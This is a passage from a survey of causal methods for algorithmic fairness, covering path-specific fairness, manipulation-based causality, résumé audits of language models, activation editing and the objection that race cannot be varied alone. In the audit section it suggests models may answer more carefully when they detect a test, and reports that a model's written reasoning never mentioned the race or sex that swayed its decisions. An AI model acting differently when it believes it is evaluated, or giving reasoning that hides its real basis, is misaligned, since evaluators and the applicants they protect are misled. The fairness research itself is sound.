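*Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2019) uses neural networks to infer the hidden factors. In its model, the protected attribute can influence both past decisions and their results, as race may influence both where police patrol and how many arrests they record. In the paper's experiments, this model estimated causal effects better than one that treated the attribute like any other feature.

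Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to *demographic parity*, a much simpler rule that requires only that a model's predictions have the same distribution in each group. Rosenblatt sets out to prove that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. On several datasets, two simple algorithms beat three purpose-built ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

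The loan example suggests that the two rules can differ. A lender who decided on age alone would be counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group does not change their age, but would still approve the groups at different rates, since group 0 is younger. This difference arises only because group and age share a cause, and many fairness models assume that no such shared cause exists. A lender could also achieve parity without counterfactual fairness by approving the most creditworthy half of one group and the least creditworthy half of the other. Rosenblatt's own recommendation to preserve the order of individuals within each group would rule this out.

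### Resolving variables and proxies

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the attribute as unfair, which is often too strict. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) offers two more selective approaches that don't require counterfactuals about individuals.

A sceptic suspects every causal path from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, which the attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if at least one causal path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If we accept having a stable job as a resolving variable, the lender's original formula shows unresolved discrimination because of the 0.1X term. Removing that term eliminates the unresolved discrimination, even though the 0.08 effect through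 jobs remains.

Someone with a more benevolent outlook accepts every path unless it passes through a *proxy*. This is a variable, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that the attribute affects and that we think should not influence the decision. A predictor R shows no *proxy discrimination* if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′ of the proxy P.

Meeting this condition can require the model to use the proxy. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a written test, and speaking another language at home lowers a person's score by 5 points. Dropping the language column leaves that penalty in the test scores. Adding 5 points to the affected applicants' scores removes it, but the column is needed to identify those applicants. Hiding a proxy is enough only when it doesn't affect any of the model's other inputs. The correction also has to equal the causal effect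 of home language on the score. If ethnicity affects both home language and, through schooling, test scores, the average gap between the two groups is the wrong correction because it also reflects differences in schooling.

The sceptic faces a similar problem, because removing the attribute's unresolved effect on a feature while keeping its resolved effect on the same feature generally requires a model that takes the attribute as an input. This may conflict with a legal ban on disparate treatment. Loftus and colleagues note that demographic parity can likewise require treating otherwise similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes prohibits.

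Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot in general reveal unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal models that produce identical records and have the same best predictor, but that predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them.

### Blocking some paths and keeping others

*Path-specific fairness* lets the analyst judge whole paths instead of single variables. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) explains that this is needed because the indirect effect combines fair and unfair paths.

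Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as a causal effect along disallowed paths. Their method estimates this effect and then searches for the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the effect is zero, or within a tolerance the analyst sets. They call the result a "fair world" and make predictions from it. If the data and assumptions do not identify the effect, they would rather have no method for now than an improper correction that preserves the discrimination.

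They use an invented set of job applicants to show why a remedy should target the causal effect instead of the raw rates. Some American states forbid employers to discriminate over past convictions. In the example, half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of the men with convictions and 20% of the men without, compared with 1% and 5% of the women. Overall, it hires 5.95% of people with convictions and 5.15% of people without, so the raw rates suggest there is almost nothing to fix. But if convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of people without. The raw rates hide this strong preference for people without convictions because the employer also prefers men, who have nearly all the convictions.

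In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) object that Nabi and Shpitser's method discards too much information about the individual, because it averages over every variable on an unfair path to avoid passing on the unfair effect. They instead correct those variables to estimate the decision the person would have received if the attribute had been different only along the unfair paths.

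A made-up employer shows how the correction works. It wants to predict its staff's annual review scores from their managers' ratings and their hours of training. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let e₁ and e₂ stand for individual differences:

- rating = 60 − 10A + e₁
- hours = 10 − 2A + 0.2 × rating + e₂
- review = rating + 2 × hours − 4A

Suppose the analyst judges that managers and reviewers mark women down unfairly, but accepts that women sign up for 2 fewer hours of training. One woman has a rating of 55 and 21 hours of training, so e₁ = 5 and e₂ = 2. The correction keeps e₁ and e₂, deletes the −10A and −4A terms, and recalculates.

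| | As recorded | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | 55 | 65 |
| Hours of training | 21 | 23 |
| Predicted review | 93 | 111 |

Her training goes up because it depended partly on the unfair rating. The effect the analyst accepted, −2A, stays. Under the averaging method, by contrast, a woman rated 75 would get the same prediction as one rated 45.

The correction assumes that e₁ and e₂ would have been the same if she had been a man. As with the student and the tutoring, no experiment could confirm this for a particular person. Anyone with access to the formula can delete the −4A and check that it is gone, but no one can check the corrected rating of 65 in the same way, because it describes a situation that never happened.

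Age is harder to handle because it has many values instead of two. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses rates of change. A small increase in age must not change the prediction along a forbidden path, and along a permitted path it must change the prediction by as much as it changes the real outcome. In the paper's example, a tool that predicts reoffending may respond to age and race only through the number of earlier offences. Sometimes no predictor can meet both requirements, and the algorithm then trades one off against the other.

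### Business necessity and the choice of paths

Which paths to block is still a moral and legal choice, and it can differ between two uses of the same causal graph. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of sex affecting a hiring decision through a physical fitness test. That path may be acceptable for a construction job but discriminatory for an accounting job. People can also disagree about a single case while accepting the same numbers. Chiappa and Gillam say that the effect of sex on Berkeley admissions through choice of department is not unfair. Loftus and colleagues think one can still judge the outcome unfair, because applicants had no control over the gender norms and lack of role models that influenced their choices.

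American employment law handles such disputes partly through the business-necessity exception. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the traditional test under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Plaintiffs first show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. To win, the plaintiffs must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In causal terms, a successful defence makes the fitness test a resolving variable, so the path through it may stay. Proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists takes more than a graph of the existing policy, because someone has to work out what a different policy would do.

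The standard for necessity can change while the causal facts stay the same. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, which would allow most causal paths through them to remain. Federal agencies are now abandoning disparate impact as a ground for enforcement. The education department (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026) and the health department (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026) dropped it in 2026. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has asked the White House to review a plan to withdraw its hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact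 Guidance*).

### Causally Fair Generation

Okanović and colleagues designed Causally Fair Generation (CFG) for language models that make up several related facts about a person at once. CFG is a program that wraps around the model and controls the facts that go into the text.

In their main example, an analyst needs stories about fictional applicants to test an employment service. She supplies each person's age and sex and asks for their education, employment status and salary. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but she accepts effects that run through education. CFG then works in five steps:

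1. **Extracting the concepts.** A language model lists the variables in the request and separates those that the analyst supplied from those that she wants filled in.
2. **Grounding in population data.** CFG fits a statistical model to a survey to learn how education, employment and salary vary together among people of a given age and sex.
3. **Getting a causal graph.** The graph comes from a library, or a language model proposes one.
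4. **Removing the chosen effects.** The analyst says which effects should go and which paths are business necessities. CFG then adjusts the survey records in causal order while keeping each person's rank. For instance, a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women gets a salary higher than that of 70% of comparable men.
5. **Writing the output.** CFG draws a record from the adjusted data and puts it in the prompt as a set of fixed facts. The language model writes the story, and CFG checks that the facts are in it and tries again if they are not.

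The language model therefore no longer sets the applicant's salary. This lets CFG work with models whose internal parameters are secret. But it also leaves the model unchanged, so any stereotypes it has learned can reappear in requests that don't go through CFG.

The team tested four open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. As in Plečko's study, they drew 8,192 records from each of three American surveys on drug use, health and employment. They added an artificial population of the same size, Census-Synth, whose causal equations they wrote themselves. The table shows the average size of the effects on the final outcomes: marijuana use, diabetes and low salary (in two datasets).

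| What CFG removed | Effect in the population data (points) | Effect in the stories (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three (total gap) | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The chosen effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, including those for intermediate outcomes such as income and obesity. In the other seven, it started below 0.8 points. These reductions are measured against the disparities in the population, which can differ from those in a language model's unaided stories.

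CFG also handles requests for an applicant's sex, which reverse the causal order. It adjusts the population first and then draws the sex from it. If the user has removed all the effects, a high salary no longer makes "male" a more likely answer for someone of a given age. With such requests, the employment gap in Census-Synth fell from 8.44 points to 0.97.

The removal was less complete when the team kept the paths through education. In Census-Synth, the direct effect of sex on salary fell from 6.65 points to 2.25, so about a third of it remained, even though the exception for education does not cover that path.

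CFG needs survey data that represent the right population, and a credible causal graph. The team tested the third step on 12 reference graphs. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reproduced the reference exactly in 51 of 60 attempts. It failed all five times on the employment survey because it assumed that the type of employer affects working hours, while in the reference graph working hours affect the type of employer. The team considers both directions plausible.

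Some choices of path need a further assumption. Suppose the analyst accepts effects that run through employment but not those that go straight from education to salary. CFG must then use a woman's actual education to calculate her job, but the education she would have had as a man to calculate her salary. No data can show how those two values are related in one person, so CFG assumes that people would keep their rank.

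When the team removed every effect on Census-Synth salaries except those through education, the gap between men and women fell from 9.27 points to 4.15. Someone who thinks it fair for sex to affect pay through education could accept most of the remaining gap, but someone who thinks girls are unfairly steered away from further study would want that path removed too. Users of CFG can choose whether to remove it.

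## Detecting bias with interventions that can be carried out

No experiment could check the corrected rating of 65 in the last section, or many of the other quantities in a path-by-path analysis. Another group of researchers, many of them statisticians, wants causal claims about bias to describe an experiment that somebody could run, at least in principle. Before asking whether race or sex affected a decision, they ask what an experimenter would change, when, and how. If nobody can say, they regard the causal claim as unclear.

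### No causation without manipulation

The classic statement of this view comes from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. He uses a framework that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin, in which a study has *units*, such as people, and at least two *treatments*, t and c, either of which each unit could receive. Every unit u then has two *potential outcomes*: Y_t(u), the outcome if u receives t, and Y_c(u), the outcome if u receives c. The causal effect of t relative to c on that unit is

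Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Nobody can observe how the same unit responds to both t and c at the same time, which Holland calls the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. He describes two ways around it. The statistical way is to give t to some units and c to others and estimate the average difference. The scientific way is to assume that a unit responds the same way each time, then try c and t in turn. This is how we know that a switch controls a light, although we would be less sure if the light had been flickering on its own.

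The subtraction makes sense only if the unit could have received either treatment. Holland considers three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam: her teacher coached her, she studied, or she is a woman. Coaching meets this condition because the teacher might not have coached her. Studying is a doubtful case because being prevented from studying is different from choosing not to. Being a woman does not meet the condition. Holland classes it as an *attribute*, which can change only if the unit becomes a different unit, so there is no second potential outcome to subtract. On his reading, the third explanation means only that women did better than men in the exam.

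Holland and Rubin's motto was "no causation without manipulation". For Holland, an arrow from an attribute to an outcome is meaningless, which would rule out the arrows leaving the attribute X in the standard fairness model.

The experiment only needs to be possible in principle, so it still qualifies if it would be too expensive or unethical to run. This rule is nevertheless stricter than Pearl's, which allows any variable in a model to be set. Having to describe the experiment also makes analysts specify which effect they mean, since "the effect of sex on hiring" could mean the effect of the name on a form or of twenty years of different schooling.

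*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (Suk and Lyu, 2026) applies this approach to exam questions. About 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a basketball question on an American university entrance exam in the 1980s, an unusually large gap. Suk and Lyu consider it ambiguous to ask how a girl would have done if she had been a boy. They prefer to ask how she would have done with a typical boy's exposure to sport. A school could change that exposure, and the exam board could remove the basketball content.

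### From a person's race to a decision-maker's perception of it

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, keep Holland's standard but still study discrimination by race, by treating a decision-maker's *perception* of a person's race as the cause instead of the person's actual race. An experimenter cannot reassign an applicant's race, but can change what a recruiter believes about it, for example by changing the name on the form.

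The treatment then also occurs at a specific time. In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places it at the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Variables already fixed by then are *pre-treatment*. The perception cannot have affected them, so an analyst can hold them constant. Variables fixed later are *post-treatment*, and holding them constant distorts the estimate.

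A made-up example shows how bad the distortion can be. A firm receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group are strong candidates and half are average, but the records do not show who is which. The interviewers pass every strong candidate, half of the average men and none of the average women. A manager then hires 80% of the strong candidates who passed and 20% of the average ones, regardless of sex. The firm ends up with 45 men and 40 women. An analyst who controls for the interview result compares the 75 men and 50 women who passed, and finds that the firm hired 60% of the men and 80% of the women. The firm appears to favour women because its unfair interviews let through only strong women.

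Choosing the date is partly a moral decision. Greiner says the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for everything that happened before it. The law does not usually hold an employer responsible for other people's discrimination, so a study of hiring can take the applicants' education as given. He contrasts this with a university that spends less on women's sport because its female students are less interested. If we think stereotypes shaped their interest and the university should counteract them, we cannot take that interest as given. The analyst then has fewer variables to hold constant, which makes hidden confounders harder to rule out.

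The approach also needs an identifiable decision-maker. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a post on the same blog, accepts a sentencing jury or a firm facing a lawsuit as decision-makers, but not "the public" or all the employers in the United States. Some critics doubt that perceptions of race can be isolated at all. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues that people often perceive race and other relevant features as parts of one another, a form of the objection in the next section.

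Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, use records of American police stops to show how much the timing of an intervention can matter. They trained small neural networks to estimate what would have happened to each driver if the police had perceived the driver as white or as Black. Measured from the decision to search, being perceived as Black raised the chance of a search by 5.5 percentage points and the chance of an arrest by 8.2 points. Measured from the decision to arrest, with the search and its findings taken as given, it raised the chance of an arrest by only 3.9 points. Both arrest estimates can be right, because the second leaves out any discrimination in deciding whom to search.

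The timing of the intervention also affects the remedy. Rahmattalabi and Xiang trained a model to predict arrests as they would have been if the police had perceived every driver as white. Correcting from the search stage onwards left a gap of 1.1 points between Black and white drivers in predicted arrests. Correcting only the arrest stage left a gap of 6.5 points, and three standard methods that use no causal model left gaps of between 7.6 and 9.6. The model with the smallest gap was also the least accurate, but it was only about a percentage point below the most accurate (92.1% against 93.3%).

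These estimates come from existing records, so they require no hidden confounders and overlap between the groups, as path-specific effects do. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that if every female applicant has a doctorate and every male applicant has a master's degree, nobody can separate the effect of sex from the effect of education. The estimates also require that the treatment of one person not change the outcome for another, as it might if a recruiter who had just seen three impressive women judged the fourth more generously. An experimenter who assigns the perception at random does not need the first two assumptions.

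### Random names on résumés

In a famous experiment of this kind, published in 2004 as "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, report that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. A better résumé also helped more when the name was white-sounding.

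The intervention here is clearly defined. The experimenters randomly assigned a name to each résumé before the employer saw it. Random assignment makes the two sets of résumés alike on average in every other respect, so a hidden difference in the applicants' qualifications cannot explain the gap.

However, the result is narrower than "the effect of race". Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that the experiment captured only the discrimination that names trigger, and that changing the applicants' postcodes would have given a different result. A name can also suggest how rich or well educated someone's parents are. If some employers were reacting to that, part of the gap was class discrimination. The experiment shows that the names mattered, but explaining why requires other evidence.

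American courts use a similar test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about workers dismissed for being gay or transgender, the Supreme Court said that the ban on treating employees worse "because of" sex relies on *but-for* causation. A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without that factor. In a passage that Mossé and colleagues quote, the court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

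A court has to apply this test to one employee and can only imagine the change, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan made it. But they measured an average over many employers, so their data cannot show that a particular employer would have called a particular applicant named Lakisha if her name had been Emily.

### Running the same application twice

An auditor can run the same application through a trained model twice, changing only the name, which neither the court nor the economists could do. An employer that received the same résumé twice might notice, or might have changed its mind in the meantime. Neither problem arises with a model, as long as the auditor starts a fresh session each time and controls any randomness in how the program picks its answer. Holland's scientific solution then works almost perfectly, and the auditor can list the applications whose outcome depends on the name.

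Many audits of language models work like this, and some find little bias. A large study by An and colleagues (2025) found race and gender differences of only 1% to 2%. Karvonen and Marks (2025), who cite that study in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that such tests were too simple.

Karvonen and Marks took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little else, interview rates for Black and white candidates were nearly equal. They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

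With details about Meta in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite direction to the gap among employers in 2004. They stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed a possible cause from the prompt, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

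The gaps were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in the second test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone). An auditor who stopped after the first test would have cleared all three models. A null result therefore applies only to the cues, instructions and context that the auditor tried.

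The lack of a gap might also mean that the model detected a test. A bare prompt with a résumé and a warning about discrimination looks rather like a test, and a model might respond more carefully when it detects one. That would explain why the gaps appeared only in more realistic prompts. But the details added to those prompts might equally have changed how the models weighed the candidates, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations. Even the realistic prompts differed from real hiring, since most had no detailed job description.

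Changing the name on a résumé revealed bias that the model's written reasoning did not. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or sex, so by the but-for test, the name made the difference each time. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning the model produced for those cases.

### PopResume

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, object that swapping names breaks the natural connections between sex or race and the rest of a person's life. A swap shows whether a program reacts to a name, but not how it would treat the men and women who actually apply, with whatever differences in education and experience they have. The PopResume dataset of 60,884 artificial résumés is meant to preserve those differences.

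The team drew each person's sex, race, age, state and education from an American population survey. They predicted years of work experience from a second survey, and sampled first names and surnames from official records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers. The applicants were between 18 and 44, and each worked in nursing, school teaching, software development, accounting or construction labour.

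Four language models scored the text of each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description. Four models that can read images scored pictures of the résumés, with and without an artificial photograph of the applicant. The combinations of model, occupation, format and protected attribute (sex or race) made 120 cases.

For each case, Yu and colleagues split the total effect of the attribute into path-specific effects. One runs through education and experience, which they treat as a business necessity, and another through name and state, which they treat as illegitimate proxies. The remainder is the direct effect. The table gives some of the results for sex, in points on the 100-point scale. Positive numbers favour men.

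| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Through qualifications | Through name and state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | 2.0 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | 0.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, teachers | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, no photo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| InternVL2-8B, construction labourers, photo | 7.2 | 7.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

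Most of the total effects were small, with a difference of less than one point in 102 of the 120 cases. Among the larger ones, Mistral 7B scored white accountants 4.3 points below others. A small average can still matter when many applicants have nearly the same score, and it can hide effects that cancel. The total for GPT-4o-mini on software developers was close to zero, but men gained 1.6 points through their qualifications and lost about as much in other ways. Yu and colleagues found six cases in which direct and indirect effects cancelled like this. In 53 cases, both qualifications and proxies had a detectable effect.

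They claim that 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph showed a direct effect, although none of those résumés stated the applicant's sex or race. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other details and used it. The models may well have done so, but this would not be a direct effect. Under the rules used to generate the résumés, sex affected only the applicant's name, education and experience, which the analysis counts as mediators. Two résumés that match in every field give the model the same input, whoever the imaginary applicant is, so the true direct effect should be zero.

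The estimation method may explain why it was not. To keep the calculation manageable, the team grouped first names as typically male, typically female or neutral, and reduced education to three levels and states to four regions. Differences within those groups then count as direct effects. The calculation also requires an estimate of how a model would score men who have women's names, but the dataset contains few such men, so overlap is again a problem. The Gemini row shows a large direct effect in favour of men and an even larger name effect against them. Together they give a disadvantage of about one point for men, which is probably a safer figure than either effect alone.

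The team controls the résumés, so an experiment could settle this. They could put a man's name on a woman's résumé, leave the rest unchanged and ask for a new score. That would measure the effect of the name without any statistical model, and PopResume's realistic profiles would still supply the mix of applicants. Yu and colleagues also suggest planting a known bias in a model to see whether their method recovers it, but they have not yet done so.

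The photographs give the models information about sex that the name and qualifications do not carry. InternVL2-8B scored male and female construction labourers almost identically without photographs, but scored the men 7.2 points higher when photographs were included. In 8 of 20 comparisons, adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect. The image generator may also have varied features such as hairstyle and glasses, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of sex. An employer can still act on this result by leaving photographs out, without knowing which feature was responsible.

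### Changing a model's internal representations

All these audits change a model's input. When researchers have access to the model's internals, they can also intervene on the computation between input and output, which can help locate a bias as well as reduce it.

When a language model processes a text, each layer turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. To find a pattern in these numbers that tracks race, Karvonen and Marks gave a model short artificial texts about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave a *direction*, u, along which the two groups differ. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

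They then removed the difference while the model was reading résumés. For a single attribute, the edit replaces each list of activations v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 2 and the other 4, then b is 3, and a résumé at 3.8 moves to 3. The rest of v stays the same. In causal graph terms, this intervenes on a mediator inside the model, setting the signal for race to the same neutral value for everyone.

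Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every word in four open-weight models. Racial and gender gaps that had remained despite the written instructions fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1.

The edit also helped to explain a bias with more than one possible cause. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black. The other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly white and are in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, but they might have been reacting to prestige or something else about the colleges. The edit sharply reduced this gap too, even though its race direction came from texts that had nothing to do with these colleges. This is decent evidence that the models were responding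 to race.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the direction may also carry other information that goes along with race in the training texts, such as class. An edit can also shrink a gap by damaging the model, though the damage here seems to have been small in most cases. Where there was no bias before the edit, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The larger drop for Gemma-3 12B suggests that the edit removed more than race and gender from that model.

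Another attempt was less successful. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan (2025) erased a representation of race from two smaller models and cut bias by about half, but that the method worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. For image generators, *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2025) proposes shifting internal variables one group at a time and repairing only those that change the output. This would leave alone the variables that merely correlate with a bias.

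Unlike Causally Fair Generation, these edits need access to the model's internals. A company that hires through another firm's commercial model usually lacks that access, so it would need the developer's help to make the edits. It can still change names and colleges in the input and measure how the output changes.

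## The objection that race and sex cannot be changed alone

Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé measures an effect of race. Holland had a related doubt, because nobody can assign a race to a person. The philosophers and legal scholars make a more fundamental objection, that race is not a separate ingredient of a person that an experimenter could vary even in imagination. If race partly consists of the neighbourhoods, schools and records that go with it, then changing race while keeping all of these the same is logically impossible.

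### The argument in four steps

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, made this case against the methods that lawyers and social scientists use to detect discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, then turned it against causal graphs in machine learning. Mossé and colleagues, who reject the conclusion, set the argument out in numbered premises, which come to this:

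1. *Causal discrimination.* An employer directly discriminates against someone by race only if that person's race causes the worse treatment.
2. *Modularity.* Race can be a cause in a causal model only if an intervention could change it without also acting on the model's other variables.
3. *Social construction.* Race partly consists of some of those other variables, so no intervention could do this.
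4. *Conclusion.* Causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The first premise is close to the but-for test in *Bostock*. Every path-specific effect, such as the direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley, depends on the second. If sex and choice of department cannot be changed separately, that direct effect is undefined, not just hard to measure.

The third premise depends on a distinction between causing something and being part of it. A cause comes before its effect and exists independently of it, as a thrown rock exists independently of the window it breaks. The atoms in a water molecule, however, make up the molecule rather than cause it, and removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties. Philosophers call this kind of relation *constitutive*.

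Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose an analyst draws "Catholic" as a node, with arrows to Sunday Mass, belief in the Pope's infallibility and belief in the resurrection. An intervention could then send every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays instead of to Mass. By modularity, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and would affect everything else as before. This is hard to believe, because Mass is one of the things that make Catholicism the religion it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim is about the category, so they accept that one person can be a Catholic and skip Mass, and that an experimenter could invent a job applicant like that.

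Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. One of Pearl's graphs of the Berkeley case has arrows from sex to career objectives and to choice of department. Drawing these arrows assumes that sex is separate from social ideas about it, and would be the same even if nobody thought of mathematics as a male subject. They answer that such ideas are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. In their view, these meanings also make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, more than an irrational dislike of a bodily feature.

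To illustrate the point, Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society where royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass (retold in Weinberger, 2023, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*). An anthropologist who concluded that capes make people step into the road would have missed that people were deferring to rank. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a *thick* ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. A causal effect alone therefore cannot identify it. She thinks we also need an account of the social meanings and practices that make up the category, and a moral theory of what is fair given what the category is.

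The argument depends on the claim that particular features are parts of race or sex and not effects of it. Mossé and colleagues distinguish two views of race. "Thin" constructionists think that society gives race its importance but that appearance and ancestry alone determine someone's race. On this view, schools and neighbourhoods are effects of race, and the third premise fails. "Thick" constructionists think that social facts also help determine someone's race. The philosopher Charles Mills, for example, listed seven criteria for racial identity, including culture, experience and self-identification. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann work out what follows if a feature is part of race or sex, but they don't say how to establish that it is. An analyst who draws an arrow from sex to choice of department can therefore disagree with them, and admissions records won't settle the disagreement.

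Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to automated decisions. In their example, Nora earns $40,000 a year and an algorithm refuses her a mortgage. She might be told that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000, or that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. The second statement requires a version of Nora who is not Latina, and Kasirzadeh and Smart ask which theory of race could supply one. Sceptics about race think there are no races to change. Constructivists such as Sally Haslanger think of a race as a group that people mark out by ancestry and appearance and place in a hierarchy, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary this for one person. The remaining theory, that race is a biological trait, would suit the mathematics, but they reject it as outdated science.

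Some critics overstate the case against counterfactual fairness by describing it as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same. Kusner and colleagues let schooling, job and address change as a result. The objection still applies to the correct description, because the method assumes modularity: the equations that determine schooling from race must stay the same when race changes.

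### Who counts as equal but for race

In her essay *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), Hu also argues that anyone who measures the effect of "race itself" has already made a moral judgement. To illustrate her example of pay with made-up numbers, suppose Black workers earn $6 an hour less than white workers, and everyone agrees that $4 of the gap exists because employers steer Black workers into worse-paid kinds of job. One analyst leaves the kind of job out of the graph and reports a direct effect of $6. Another includes it as a mediator and reports a direct effect of $2. They agree on every cause of the gap but disagree about whether steering is part of how race works or something separate from it. If the direct effect is the measure of discrimination, they also disagree about how much discrimination there is. Hu points out that an analyst who keeps adding mediators can make the direct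 effect disappear.

Hu argues that even a résumé experiment does not avoid this problem, because Greg and Jamal are not identical in everything but their names. Experimenters match the contents of the résumés, but not traits such as favourite colour or pet ownership, because they think employers ought to treat people with equal résumés equally. Hu agrees with that principle and accepts the results as evidence of discrimination, but she denies that the experimenters reached that conclusion by following a neutral rule. A similar gap between applicants named Katie and applicants named Claire would not make anyone suspect discrimination, because Claires are not a social group.

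In an earlier essay in Phenomenal World (2019), she finds the same logic in path-specific fairness. Analysts still switch race between white and Black at the top of a causal graph, then keep the effects that pass through paths they consider fair.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* extends the point to perceived race. When a prosecutor reads a file to decide whether to bring charges, a Black-sounding name may also suggest a low income or a criminal record, as several experiments have found. If these beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who holds them fixed removes part of the effect under study. A researcher may still argue for holding them fixed because prosecutors may properly consider a criminal record, but that is a moral argument. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to either choice, but they want researchers to state and defend it.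 They also say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible. Their position is much milder than the fourth step of the argument and easier to accept.

### Changing a part of race, or a sign of it

Some researchers accept most of the objection and estimate the effects of particular components of race instead of race as a whole. In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compared race to a bundle of sticks. An experimenter can't replace the whole bundle, but can swap one stick, such as a name or a neighbourhood, and measure the effect.

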